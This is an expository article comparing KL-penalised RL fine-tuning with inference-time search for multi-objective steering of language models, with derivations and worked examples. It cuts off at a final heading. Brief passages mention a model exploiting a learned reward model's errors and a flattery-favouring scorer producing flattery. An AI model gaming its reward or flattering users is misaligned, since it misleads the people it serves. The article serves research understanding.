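# Inference-time search and RL fine-tuning as ways to steer language models toward several objectives

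## Two ways to steer a language model with a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning and inference-time search are two ways to get a language model to produce more of the responses people want, such as helpful, safe, correct or brief ones. Both use a reward, which is a numerical score for each response. RL fine-tuning uses the reward during training to change the model itself. Inference-time search leaves the model unchanged and uses the reward during inference, when the trained model is run on a user's request, to find a good response among the many it can generate. Developers usually want several qualities at once, and these conflict, since a complete answer is rarely the shortest and a cautious one can be less useful.

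### Responses as samples, rewards as scores

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every token that could come first, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(y | x) = p(first token | x) · p(second token | x, first token) · …

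For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and generating a response means sampling from that distribution. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities. A frozen model keeps the same weights during steering. The base model is the one that search samples from or RL starts from. It has often had some training already, for instance on example answers to instructions.

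A scorer assigns the number r(x, y) to a response. It can be a program that checks an answer to a mathematics problem, a simple measurement such as length, or a learned reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how reward models are usually trained. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers then fit a network so that the difference between its scores for the two responses predicts the choice. They typically use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a one-point lead corresponds to about a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The reward model approximates human judgement, which is itself noisy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two earlier projects in which labellers agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

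### RL fine-tuning in outline

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the training loop:

1. The model generates responses to prompts from a training set.
2. The scorer rates them.
3. An optimiser adjusts the weights a little, making responses that did better than average more likely and the others less likely.

The loop runs over thousands of batches of prompts or more. Unchecked, it pushes the model toward putting all its probability on the top-scoring response, because that distribution has the highest expected reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this holds even if the reward is perfect. A model asked for a story would give everyone the same story. If the reward is learned, the model may also exploit the scorer's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the standard remedy.

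The remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(q‖p) = the average of log[q(y)/p(y)] over responses y drawn from q

p is the base model and q is the model being trained. In practice, the training code keeps a copy of the base model in memory and compares the two models' log-probabilities token by token.

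Algorithms differ in how they carry out the third step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far any one update can move the model, and uses an additional network to estimate how good each token was. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is common in training for reasoning, drops that network and compares each response with a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

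### The distribution that the penalty selects

For a given prompt, the objective of RL fine-tuning with a KL penalty is

J(q) = E[r] − β·KL(q‖p)

where E[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from q, and β sets the price of departing from the base model. A smaller β means a stronger reward. One might expect that finding the best q takes a long optimisation. On paper it takes a few lines, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a particularly short version. Define a new distribution t by reweighting the base model:

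t(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z is the sum of p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Now measure how far any candidate q lies from t:

KL(q‖t) = E[log q(y) − log t(y)]

= E[log q(y) − log p(y)] − E[r]/β + log Z

= KL(q‖p) − E[r]/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖t)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals t. So t, usually called the tilted distribution, is the only optimal distribution, and maximising the penalised reward means bringing q as close as possible to t. The proof assumes only that the reward has an upper limit and that the base model gives every response nonzero probability.

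To see what the tilt does, suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain and the model has only four possible responses.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vague | 0.50 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.016 |
| B: correct, long | 0.30 | 1 | 0.238 | 0.071 |
| C: correct, short | 0.15 | 2 | 0.323 | 0.264 |
| D: correct, short, warns about bleach | 0.05 | 3 | 0.293 | 0.649 |

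At β = 1, response D has the highest reward, but C is still slightly more likely because the base model generates C three times as often. Halving β makes D much more likely than C. Always answering D at β = 1 would score near zero on the objective, because the penalty of log(1/0.05), about 3.0, nearly cancels the reward of 3. The unchanged base model scores 0.75, and the tilted distribution scores 1.23.

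The formula is much older than its use with language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Dymetman traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. One new use is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced to train a model directly on preference pairs, without RL or a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for r to express the reward in terms of the trained model's own probabilities, and the unknown Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

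### One target, two approximations

Nobody can compute t exactly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Korbak and colleagues observe that statisticians have two standard ways to avoid computing such a sum, and that both have counterparts in language models. One is to pick a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and look for the member closest to the target. RL fine-tuning does this with the family of all distributions that the network can represent with some setting of its weights. The other is to draw samples that follow the target, at least approximately, without computing t itself. Search methods do this with a frozen model. The crudest method is to discard an unacceptable response and generate another.

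Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, base their account of inference-time computation on the same idea, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to agents whose underlying model is available only as a black box. Metropolis–Hastings, which repeatedly revises one response, converges to t given enough steps. Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, does not target t exactly. It has no fixed β, and a larger n favors high-reward responses more strongly.

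Because RL and search share a target, they also share its flaws. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways steering can fail: choosing a target that does not capture what people want, and approximating a good target badly. If a scorer overrates flattery, the tilted distribution contains too much flattery, and both a perfect RL run and a perfect search would produce it. Both methods also depend on the base model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a response with zero base probability stays at zero under the penalty, and that long responses can have positive but extremely small probabilities. A response with base probability 10⁻³⁰ would need a reward about 69β higher to become as likely as one that the base model generates almost every time.

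In RL, the equivalence holds for the objective, but actual training runs follow it only loosely. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges that PPO- and GRPO-style algorithms optimise stand-ins for the objective. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policy that GRPO settles on if its limit on update size is ignored, and this policy is not the exponential tilt. One reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and of 10, 10, 0, 0 both become 1, 1, −1, −1, whereas in the tilted distribution multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The other reason is GRPO's penalty, which was meant to estimate KL(q‖p) but acts essentially like KL(p‖q) during optimisation. Removing the division and penalising KL(q‖p) itself restores the tilt. *f-GRPO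 and Beyond* (2026) does derive an exponential form for GRPO with very large groups, but with the standardised reward in the exponent.

Some developers drop the penalty. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, mostly studies training on checkable answers with β = 0. Without the penalty, the formula no longer defines a target. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, Dymetman notes, every distribution that yields only correct answers is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer. A small positive β breaks the tie in favour of the base model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. But a network that cannot represent that distribution exactly may still concentrate on a few correct answers. A comparison between search and an RL-trained model therefore depends on which objective the training run used, since the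 two may have had different targets.

### Learning in advance or computing on arrival

The tilted distribution is different for every prompt. RL fine-tuning fits one set of weights to all of these distributions before any user sends a prompt, and afterwards the model answers with a single sample. Dai and Du say that fine-tuning "amortizes" the search, because developers do the extra computation once, in training, and all later requests benefit from it. Search works on the distribution for one prompt when that prompt arrives, and repeats the extra computation for each new prompt.

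*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) argues that using a single approximation for all prompts gives up some quality on each to do well on average, while a method that samples from the target distribution for one prompt gets closer to it as the compute budget grows. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the budget must be, and the required budget may be impractically large if the base model rarely produces good responses.

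The two routes also differ in what they require.

| | RL fine-tuning | Search with a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Its weights, and hardware to update them | Generated text; for some methods, token probabilities |
| Data | Training prompts, plus any data behind the scorer | Only the data behind the scorer |
| Scorer | During training | At run time, for every request |
| Work per request | One response | Many responses or revisions |

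The choice between the two methods often depends on whether a developer has access to the model's weights. Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid API that returns text, so outside developers cannot run the RL loop on them. Even with the weights, RL training is resource-intensive. Lambert counts up to four models for PPO: the model being trained, its unchanged copy, the reward model and the network that estimates token values. Faria and Smith's search method requires only that the model can continue a partial response. They expect it to work through a text-only API, although they tested it only on models with public weights.

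Inference-time search needs a scorer at run time, a requirement people tend to overlook. A program that compares answers with known solutions can supply rewards for training, but it cannot guide search on a new question whose solution nobody has. An RL-trained model can still be used on such a question because it no longer needs the scorer.

### Why several objectives sharpen the choice

Steering a model toward several objectives requires combining their scores into one, usually by a weighted sum, and users may disagree about the weights. *One Model for All* (2026) objects that ordinary RL from human preferences commits everyone to one average preference that the developer chose. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes the standard extension to several objectives, which is to fine-tune on one weighted reward, so the weights are still the same for every user.

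A new trade-off changes r in the formula but not p. In the wine stain example, suppose a user does not mind long answers, so the reward of response B rises from 1 to 2. At β = 1, B's share of the tilted distribution rises from 24% to 46%. A search procedure targets this new distribution by using the new scores on the next request. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), for example, the user supplies the weights, and several reward models guide a frozen base model accordingly. A model fine-tuned on the old rewards still approximates the old target and must be retrained to approximate the new one. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026), which concerns diffusion models rather than language models, calls it impractical to retrain for every possible weighting.

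This is a good argument for search, but it is weaker than it first looks, because some fine-tuning methods also handle new weights without retraining. *One Model for All* and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) both aim for a model that adapts its responses to whatever weights the user specifies, so that one training run can cover a range of trade-offs. Other researchers train one model per objective and combine the models afterwards. Neither approach obviously helps with a new objective. For example, if a company decides that its assistant must stop quoting competitors' prices, none of the existing weights will cover that rule. With search, the company needs a scorer for the new rule but can leave the model unchanged.

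## Turning several objectives into one target

The tilted distribution needs a single reward, and any function that combines several scores into one is called a scalarisation. The usual choice is the weighted sum,

r(y) = w₁·r₁(y) + w₂·r₂(y) + …

with weights that are never negative and add up to one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such linear functions "by far the most popular" choice for decision problems with several objectives.

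### Scores on a common scale

The best starting point is a separate scorer for each objective. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* that reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together frequently did worse than models trained on one objective. Training a mixed scorer also builds in a trade-off between the objectives that nobody can adjust later.

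Raw scores from different scorers are rarely comparable. For example, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call software tools, using a correctness reward that runs from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. With equal weights, correctness can move the total six times as far as format can. The standard remedy is to subtract each scorer's mean and divide by its standard deviation. For search, a developer can estimate both numbers once, from base-model responses to typical prompts, and keep them fixed. In a weighted sum, only the division matters, because a constant added to every response's score cancels in the tilted distribution. The subtraction also matters for some of the other rules below.

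In RL, it also matters whether rewards are standardised before or after they are added. GRPO normally adds the rewards first, then standardises the total within each group of responses. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO assigns them −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better response passed both tests in the second case. Liu and colleagues standardise each reward before adding, so the responses in the second case get −1.41 and 1.41. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average tool-calling accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

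It helps to check whether the objectives conflict before choosing weights. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tried two checks that take little compute. They measured how often two objectives favour different responses in the preference data, and how strongly the two scores correlate across the starting model's responses. On data with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in 3% of pairs and had a correlation of 0.98, and training improved both at every weighting. Helpfulness and concision favoured different responses in 77% of pairs, and changing the weights traded one off against the other.

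The measurements failed on data that GPT-4 had rated, where correlations were above 0.8 but no trained model improved both objectives. Much of the apparent conflict came from the text the trained models produced, which ran up to about 970 words per response and was heavily repetitive. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses with repetition suppressed, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They could not tell whether the responses had improved or the scorer just penalized repetition. Either way, any such comparison should report response length and repetition alongside the scores.

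### The Pareto front

One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A response that no other response dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the scores of all such responses form the Pareto front. The same definitions apply to models if we compare their average scores.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and the model has four possible responses. The last two columns give the tilted distribution at β = 1, with the weight on helpfulness first.

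| Response | Base probability | Helpfulness | Safety | Tilted, 0.6/0.4 | Tilted, 0.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: advises calling a plumber | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| B: names a drain cleaner, with a short warning | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| C: full instructions for a strong acid, no warnings | 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| D: suggests pouring in whatever is under the sink | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

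With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B's weighted score is 0.6·1 + 0.4·1 = 1, so its base probability is multiplied by e¹, which gives 0.815. The four products add up to 2.381, so B's share in the 0.6/0.4 column is 0.815/2.381, or 0.34.

A, B and C all dominate D and are Pareto-optimal, and B is the compromise between A and C. Yet no choice of weights gives B the highest score. If w is the weight on helpfulness, A scores 2(1 − w), B scores 1 and C scores 3w. B beats A only when w is above 1/2 and beats C only when w is below 1/3, which can't both be true. A procedure that always picks the highest weighted sum therefore switches directly from A to C at w = 0.4. On a plot of safety against helpfulness, the straight line from A to C passes through a safety of 1.33 at B's level of helpfulness, and B lies below it. Such a dip is called a concave (or non-convex) region of the front.

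Sampling from the tilted distribution still returns B 34% or 26% of the time, because B's score is always close to the highest and the base model produces it often. This depends on a moderate β. With weights of 0.6/0.4, sampling returns B 33% of the time at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it returns B 0.2% of the time and C nearly always.

Published claims about concave regions seem to conflict. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) states that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture them, and *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) says much the same. But *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this failure concerns deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation. If policies may randomise, as language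 models do, weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy.

The drain example shows how both can be right. A model that answers with A two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time averages 1 on helpfulness and 1.33 on safety, so on average it dominates a model that always answers B. But a third of its users receive dangerous instructions and the rest receive no instructions. Whether the concave region matters therefore depends on whether the developer judges averages or single responses, and safety is usually judged by single responses. Qiu and colleagues' result also may not carry over to training, because it covers all randomised policies and a real network can represent only some of them. The problem described in the 2025 paper is the irregular relation between a network's parameters and its scores.

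Qiu and colleagues add that even where weighted sums can reach every trade-off, the weights can be a poor way to control the result. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in the example always chooses A at w = 0.39 and always chooses C at w = 0.41. The penalty removes this jump, and at β = 1 the same change in w moves C's share from 5.7% to 6.2%. At this β, raising w by 0.1 multiplies the odds of C against A by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

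That predictability helps developers choose the weights. They can score one saved batch of base-model responses and reweight it to estimate the average scores for many choices of weights, without generating more responses. This works as long as the tilt is mild enough that a few responses do not dominate the estimate. In the example, weights of 0.6/0.4 give averages of 0.72 for helpfulness and 1.28 for safety, and weights of 0.3/0.7 give 0.38 and 1.56. People find it easier to choose between outcomes like these than between abstract weights.

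### Limits, priorities and the worst-served objective

A weighted sum lets gains on one objective make up for losses on any other, even one that should never be traded away. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a 2026 position paper, separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that must remain non-negotiable. A constraint gives unsafe responses a probability of zero, which a large penalty does not do. Subtracting 5 points from the score of unsafe responses at β = 1 divides their odds by about 150, but enough extra helpfulness can offset the penalty.

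Other scalarisations treat the drain question differently:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum, 0.6/0.4 | C |
| Highest weighted sum, 0.3/0.7 | A |
| Safety of at least 1, then highest helpfulness | B |
| Highest safety, with helpfulness only to break ties | A |
| Highest score on the worst-served objective | B |

A constraint is naturally expressed as a threshold. With a frozen model, one line of code can discard every response that scores below the limit. The remaining responses can still follow a tilted distribution. If safety must be at least 1 and helpfulness is the only reward, B gets 62% of the probability and A gets 38%. The developer needs a fallback, such as a standard refusal, for prompts where no response passes. A response that a reward model wrongly rates as safe will still get through.

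Under strict priority, the second objective matters only when outputs tie on the first. Fine-grained scores almost never tie, so the second objective has almost no influence. Rounding the first score into a few bands creates more ties and lets the second objective decide more often.

Maximising the lowest objective score protects against neglecting any one objective, but the choice depends heavily on the scale of the scores, including the zero point. Adding 2 to every safety score would change the choice in the table from B to C. The Tchebycheff scalarisation removes the dependence on the zero point by measuring how far a response falls short of the best available score on each objective. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the example, it chooses B for any helpfulness weight between 1/4 and 1/2. Qiu and colleagues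 prove that, as the weights vary, this rule covers the whole front, including concave regions.

Priorities also matter in RL because a model may learn the easier objective first, whatever its weight. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition benchmark, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Granting the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With their method, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length then had the expected effect as well.

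Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object that such a gate discards information, since it treats a short wrong answer and a long wrong answer alike. Their method works on advantages, the signed numbers that determine whether the optimiser makes a response more or less likely. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 for correctness and 1 for brevity, simple addition gives 0.5, and training reinforces a wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues instead shrink the main advantage when the two conflict:

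A = A_main · [1 − tanh(α·|A_other| / |A_main|)]

With α = 1 the result is about −0.02, so brevity can make it less negative but not positive. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B averaged 53.4% accuracy before training, 51.0% after GRPO with summed rewards and 59.9% with the new rule. The share of answers within the length limit, the secondary objective, also rose, from 81.2% under ordinary GRPO to 87.6% under the new rule.

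### Changing the weights after RL training

The oldest way to offer several trade-offs between objectives is to run RL once for each weighting. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, reduced this to one run per objective. They start each run from the same model, train one specialist for each reward, and then average the specialists' parameters:

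θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

The user chooses the λs after training, and the averaged network takes no more compute to run than a single model. Averaging works here because fine-tuning from a shared starting point keeps the specialists close together, and each reward for an averaged model is at least the corresponding weighted average of the specialists' rewards. Averaging the parameters of two arbitrary neural networks usually produces one that performs badly. On summarization with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the averaged models traced nearly the same front as separate RL runs. The area between the front and an ideal point (smaller is better) was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for the RL runs on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts.

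Later evidence is less favorable to averaging models. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models at several weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness with a multi-objective version of DPO. To reach a new weighting, they averaged the two nearest models and compared the result with a model trained directly for it. They detected no difference in five of ten comparisons, but with 90% of the weight on helpfulness, the averaged model did much worse on helpfulness. They used one training run per model and tested only midpoints, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Averaging can approximate a new weighting without another training run, but direct training is worthwhile for a trade-off that many people will use. Another option is to keep the specialist models separate and combine their next-token probabilities during generation.

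*One Model for All* needs only one training run. Its method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), writes the weights as numbers in the prompt, before the user's request. During training, each prompt comes with one of eleven weightings, from 0/1 to 1/0, and PPO updates the model on an objective that combines the weighted sum of the rewards with a penalty. The penalty applies when the model's average rewards, after normalisation, are too far from the weights themselves. At each step the algorithm rebalances the two parts to find an update that improves both. The weights therefore set both the relative importance of each reward and its target level. Because the normalisation gives an average response a reward of 1 on each objective, while weights of 0.5/0.5 set a target of 0.5, the penalty can pull both rewards down.

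The experiments used Llama-2-7B on one 48 GB graphics card. The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of score space that a set of outcomes dominates, and larger values are better.

| Method | Training runs | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| One RL run per weighting | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 6.10 | 8.91 |

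The comparison with separate RL runs is somewhat unfair, since that baseline covered five weightings and MOC covered eleven, and extra points can only enlarge the hypervolume. Rewarded soups used all eleven weightings and still scored lower, so the number of points does not fully explain MOC's lead. MOC had no lead over separate runs on control, since with both methods the order of the outcomes matched the order of the weights perfectly. MOC also kept the right order for weightings that were not used in training, but the training set included both extremes, so every new weighting lay between ones that were. All the scores came from reward models, with no human ratings.

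### Whether control must happen at inference time

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls a model steerably pluralistic if people can steer it to reflect particular perspectives. The 2026 position paper argues that this kind of alignment requires control at inference time, because retraining a large model for every configuration of preferences is infeasible. That rules out a separate RL run for each weighting, but not training a single model to read the objective weights from its prompt, as MOC does. The argument therefore supports letting users set the trade-off after training, but does not show that this requires search.

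How far conditioned models can replace search depends on how well they cover the front. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark from outside language modelling, reports that some policies conditioned on weights missed stretches of a concave, broken front, some settled on locally good solutions, and some never reached the extreme of an objective whose reward was rare. A perfect ordering of outcomes would not rule out these failures, because eleven nearly identical outcomes can still be in the right order. A developer should therefore sweep the weights, plot the average scores, and look for gaps and for extremes that fall short of what a specialist achieves.

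The position paper's distinction between trade-offs and constraints is a better argument for inference-time checks. A prompt that puts all the weight on safety makes unsafe responses less likely but does not rule them out. Enforcing a limit on every response requires checking each one when it is produced, whether the model is conditioned or frozen.

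## Best-of-n: generate several responses and keep the best

Best-of-n is the simplest search method that uses a scorer. With several objectives, it has four steps:

1. Generate n responses to the prompt with the frozen model, each independently of the others.
2. Score every response on every objective and save the scores.
3. Combine each response's scores into one number, for example with a weighted sum.
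4. Return the response with the highest number.

Best-of-n works with a text-only API. It takes n times as much generation as a single answer, but the n responses can be generated in parallel.

### Re-ranking one pool for new weights

The weights matter only in the third step. Suppose the pool for the blocked-drain question contains response A twice, B once and C once. Weights of 0.6/0.4 on helpfulness and safety select C, weights of 0.3/0.7 select A, and the rule that protects the worst-served objective selects B. All three use the same saved scores, so a user can change the weights with a slider and immediately see which answer is selected. Adding an objective requires scoring each saved response on it, but not generating new responses.

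*MINT* (2026) uses a saved pool in this way to prepare training data. It draws eight candidates for each turn of a conversation and saves their scores on every objective, so developers can try another selection rule without running the judge again. Near-duplicates would offer little choice, so it also adds short prompts that push the model toward different trade-offs. These prompts change the candidates' distribution, whereas the formulas below assume independent draws from a single distribution.

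Re-ranking can only return what the pool contains. If the base model produces a certain response with probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula applies if p is the total probability of all acceptable responses. Response C has a base probability of 0.05, so a pool of four contains it 18.5% of the time, and a pool needs 59 responses to have a 95% chance of containing it. When p is small, a 95% chance requires about 3/p responses, which is 30,000 for p = 10⁻⁴.

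### The target moves as n grows

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each output when no two responses have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single base-model response scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n responses scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which all n score lower leaves

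P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the combined scores in the drain example are 0 for D, 0.8 for A, 1 for B and 1.8 for C. The probability that a single response scores no higher than B is F = 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.95, and the probability that it scores lower than B is F⁻ = 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.65. At n = 4, best-of-n therefore returns B with probability 0.95⁴ − 0.65⁴ = 0.636.

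| n | A: call a plumber | B: drain cleaner, short warning | C: strong acid, no warnings | D: whatever is under the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | 17.8% | 63.6% | 18.5% | 0.05% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 43.9% | 56.0% | about 0 |
| 64 | about 0 | 3.8% | 96.2% | about 0 |

A developer who tests this system at n = 4 will mostly see the compromise, B. If someone later raises n to 64 to improve quality, the system will nearly always return C, the acid instructions. This happens even when the scorer is accurate, because C has the highest weighted sum. An imperfect scorer adds the problem of over-optimisation.

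No tilted distribution matches the row for n = 4. Compared with the base model, best-of-4 multiplies the odds of B against A by 6.0, which corresponds to β = 0.11, but the odds of C against B by only 1.75, which corresponds to β = 1.4. The mismatch arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the combined scores, so B's narrow lead over A counts as much as a wide one would. Multiplying all the combined scores by ten would sharpen a tilted distribution but leave the best-of-n probabilities unchanged.

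### Distance from the base model and win rate

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Many papers give this upper bound as the exact value.

To see why, arrange the responses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, and give each a segment as long as its base probability. D occupies 0 to 0.15, A 0.15 to 0.65, B 0.65 to 0.95 and C the rest. Sampling from the base model amounts to picking a random point on the line and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and uses the one furthest to the right. All n points lie below v with probability vⁿ, so the rightmost point has density n·vⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from a single random point is

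∫₀¹ n·vⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·vⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n

This would be the right answer if the output revealed the exact point, but it reveals only the segment. Best-of-n lands in a segment from a to b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, and the base model does so with probability b − a. The segment therefore contributes

(bⁿ − aⁿ) · log[(bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a)]

to the true KL divergence. Jensen's inequality, applied to the convex function u·log u, shows that this is never more than the integral over the same segment. Adding up the segments gives the bound.

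The gap between the formula and the true KL divergence is at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the squared probabilities of the responses under the base model. The formula is therefore accurate for long, open-ended answers, where each response is extremely unlikely, but it can be far off for short ones. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues asked the 9-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Gemma 2 for the capital of France, and the formula was loose by about n = 20.

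They also propose an estimate based on the base probability of the returned response, which requires access to token probabilities. In the drain example at n = 4, the estimate averages 0.59 nats, between the true value of 0.53 and the formula's 0.64. Researchers often compare best-of-n with RL by plotting reward against KL divergence. Using the formula in these plots overstates how far best-of-n has moved from the base model, which makes it look worse than it is.

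The win rate is the probability that a best-of-n response scores higher than a single base-model response, with ties counting half. It is at most n/(n + 1). The n candidates and the single response all come from the same model, so if there are no ties, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest, and the highest is one of the n candidates with probability n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower the win rate.

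| n | KL divergence, actual | log n − (n − 1)/n | Win rate, actual | n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 76% | 80% |
| 16 | 1.51 | 1.84 | 90% | 94% |
| 64 | 2.77 | 3.17 | 97% | 98% |

These win rates are based on the scorer's judgement, which people may disagree with. At n = 64, wins for response C make up almost all of the 97%.

A related method keeps generating until a response reaches a chosen threshold score. If the base model reaches it with probability w, this takes 1/w attempts on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/w) nats from the base model and has a win rate of 1 − w/2. Requiring a combined score of at least 1 in the drain example makes w = 0.35, so the method needs 2.9 attempts on average for a win rate of 82.5% at 1.05 nats. Best-of-8 does slightly better, with 84.6% at 1.02 nats, but generates eight responses every time. Beirami and colleagues find more generally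 that best-of-n has the better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, while the threshold method raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n changes only the last step. It picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β), instead of always returning the top one. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large β, it is equivalent to drawing one response from the base model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduces over-optimisation when the scorer is poor.

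In a large pool, response y makes up a share of about p(y), and each copy has weight exp(r(y)/β). The chance of returning y is therefore close to p(y)·exp(r(y)/β) divided by the total over all responses, which is the tilted distribution. With β fixed, increasing n brings the output closer to that one target instead of moving the target. In the drain example with β = 1, even four candidates come fairly close:

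| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-4 | 49% | 34% | 9% | 8% |
| Tilted distribution | 47% | 34% | 13% | 6% |

C falls short because most pools of four do not contain it.

The necessary pool size depends heavily on β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, if s is the distribution of soft best-of-n and t is the tilted distribution,

KL(t‖s) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

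where V is the variance of exp(r/β) under the base model, divided by its squared mean. In the worst case with scores between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats with 14 candidates at β = 0.5, but needs about 55,000 at β = 0.1. Actual divergences can be much smaller. For soft best-of-4 in the drain example, the bound is 0.043 nats and the true value is 0.007.

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that soft best-of-n never moves further from the base model than the tilted distribution does, whatever the pool size. They also show how to check the distance from the scores alone. If λᵢ is the probability of picking candidate i, compute

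λ₁·log(nλ₁) + … + λₙ·log(nλₙ)

for a number of pools and take the average. The expected value is at least the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model, and exceeds that of the tilted distribution by less than log 2. Unlike the estimate for ordinary best-of-n, this one does not require token probabilities.

### When best-of-n matches RL

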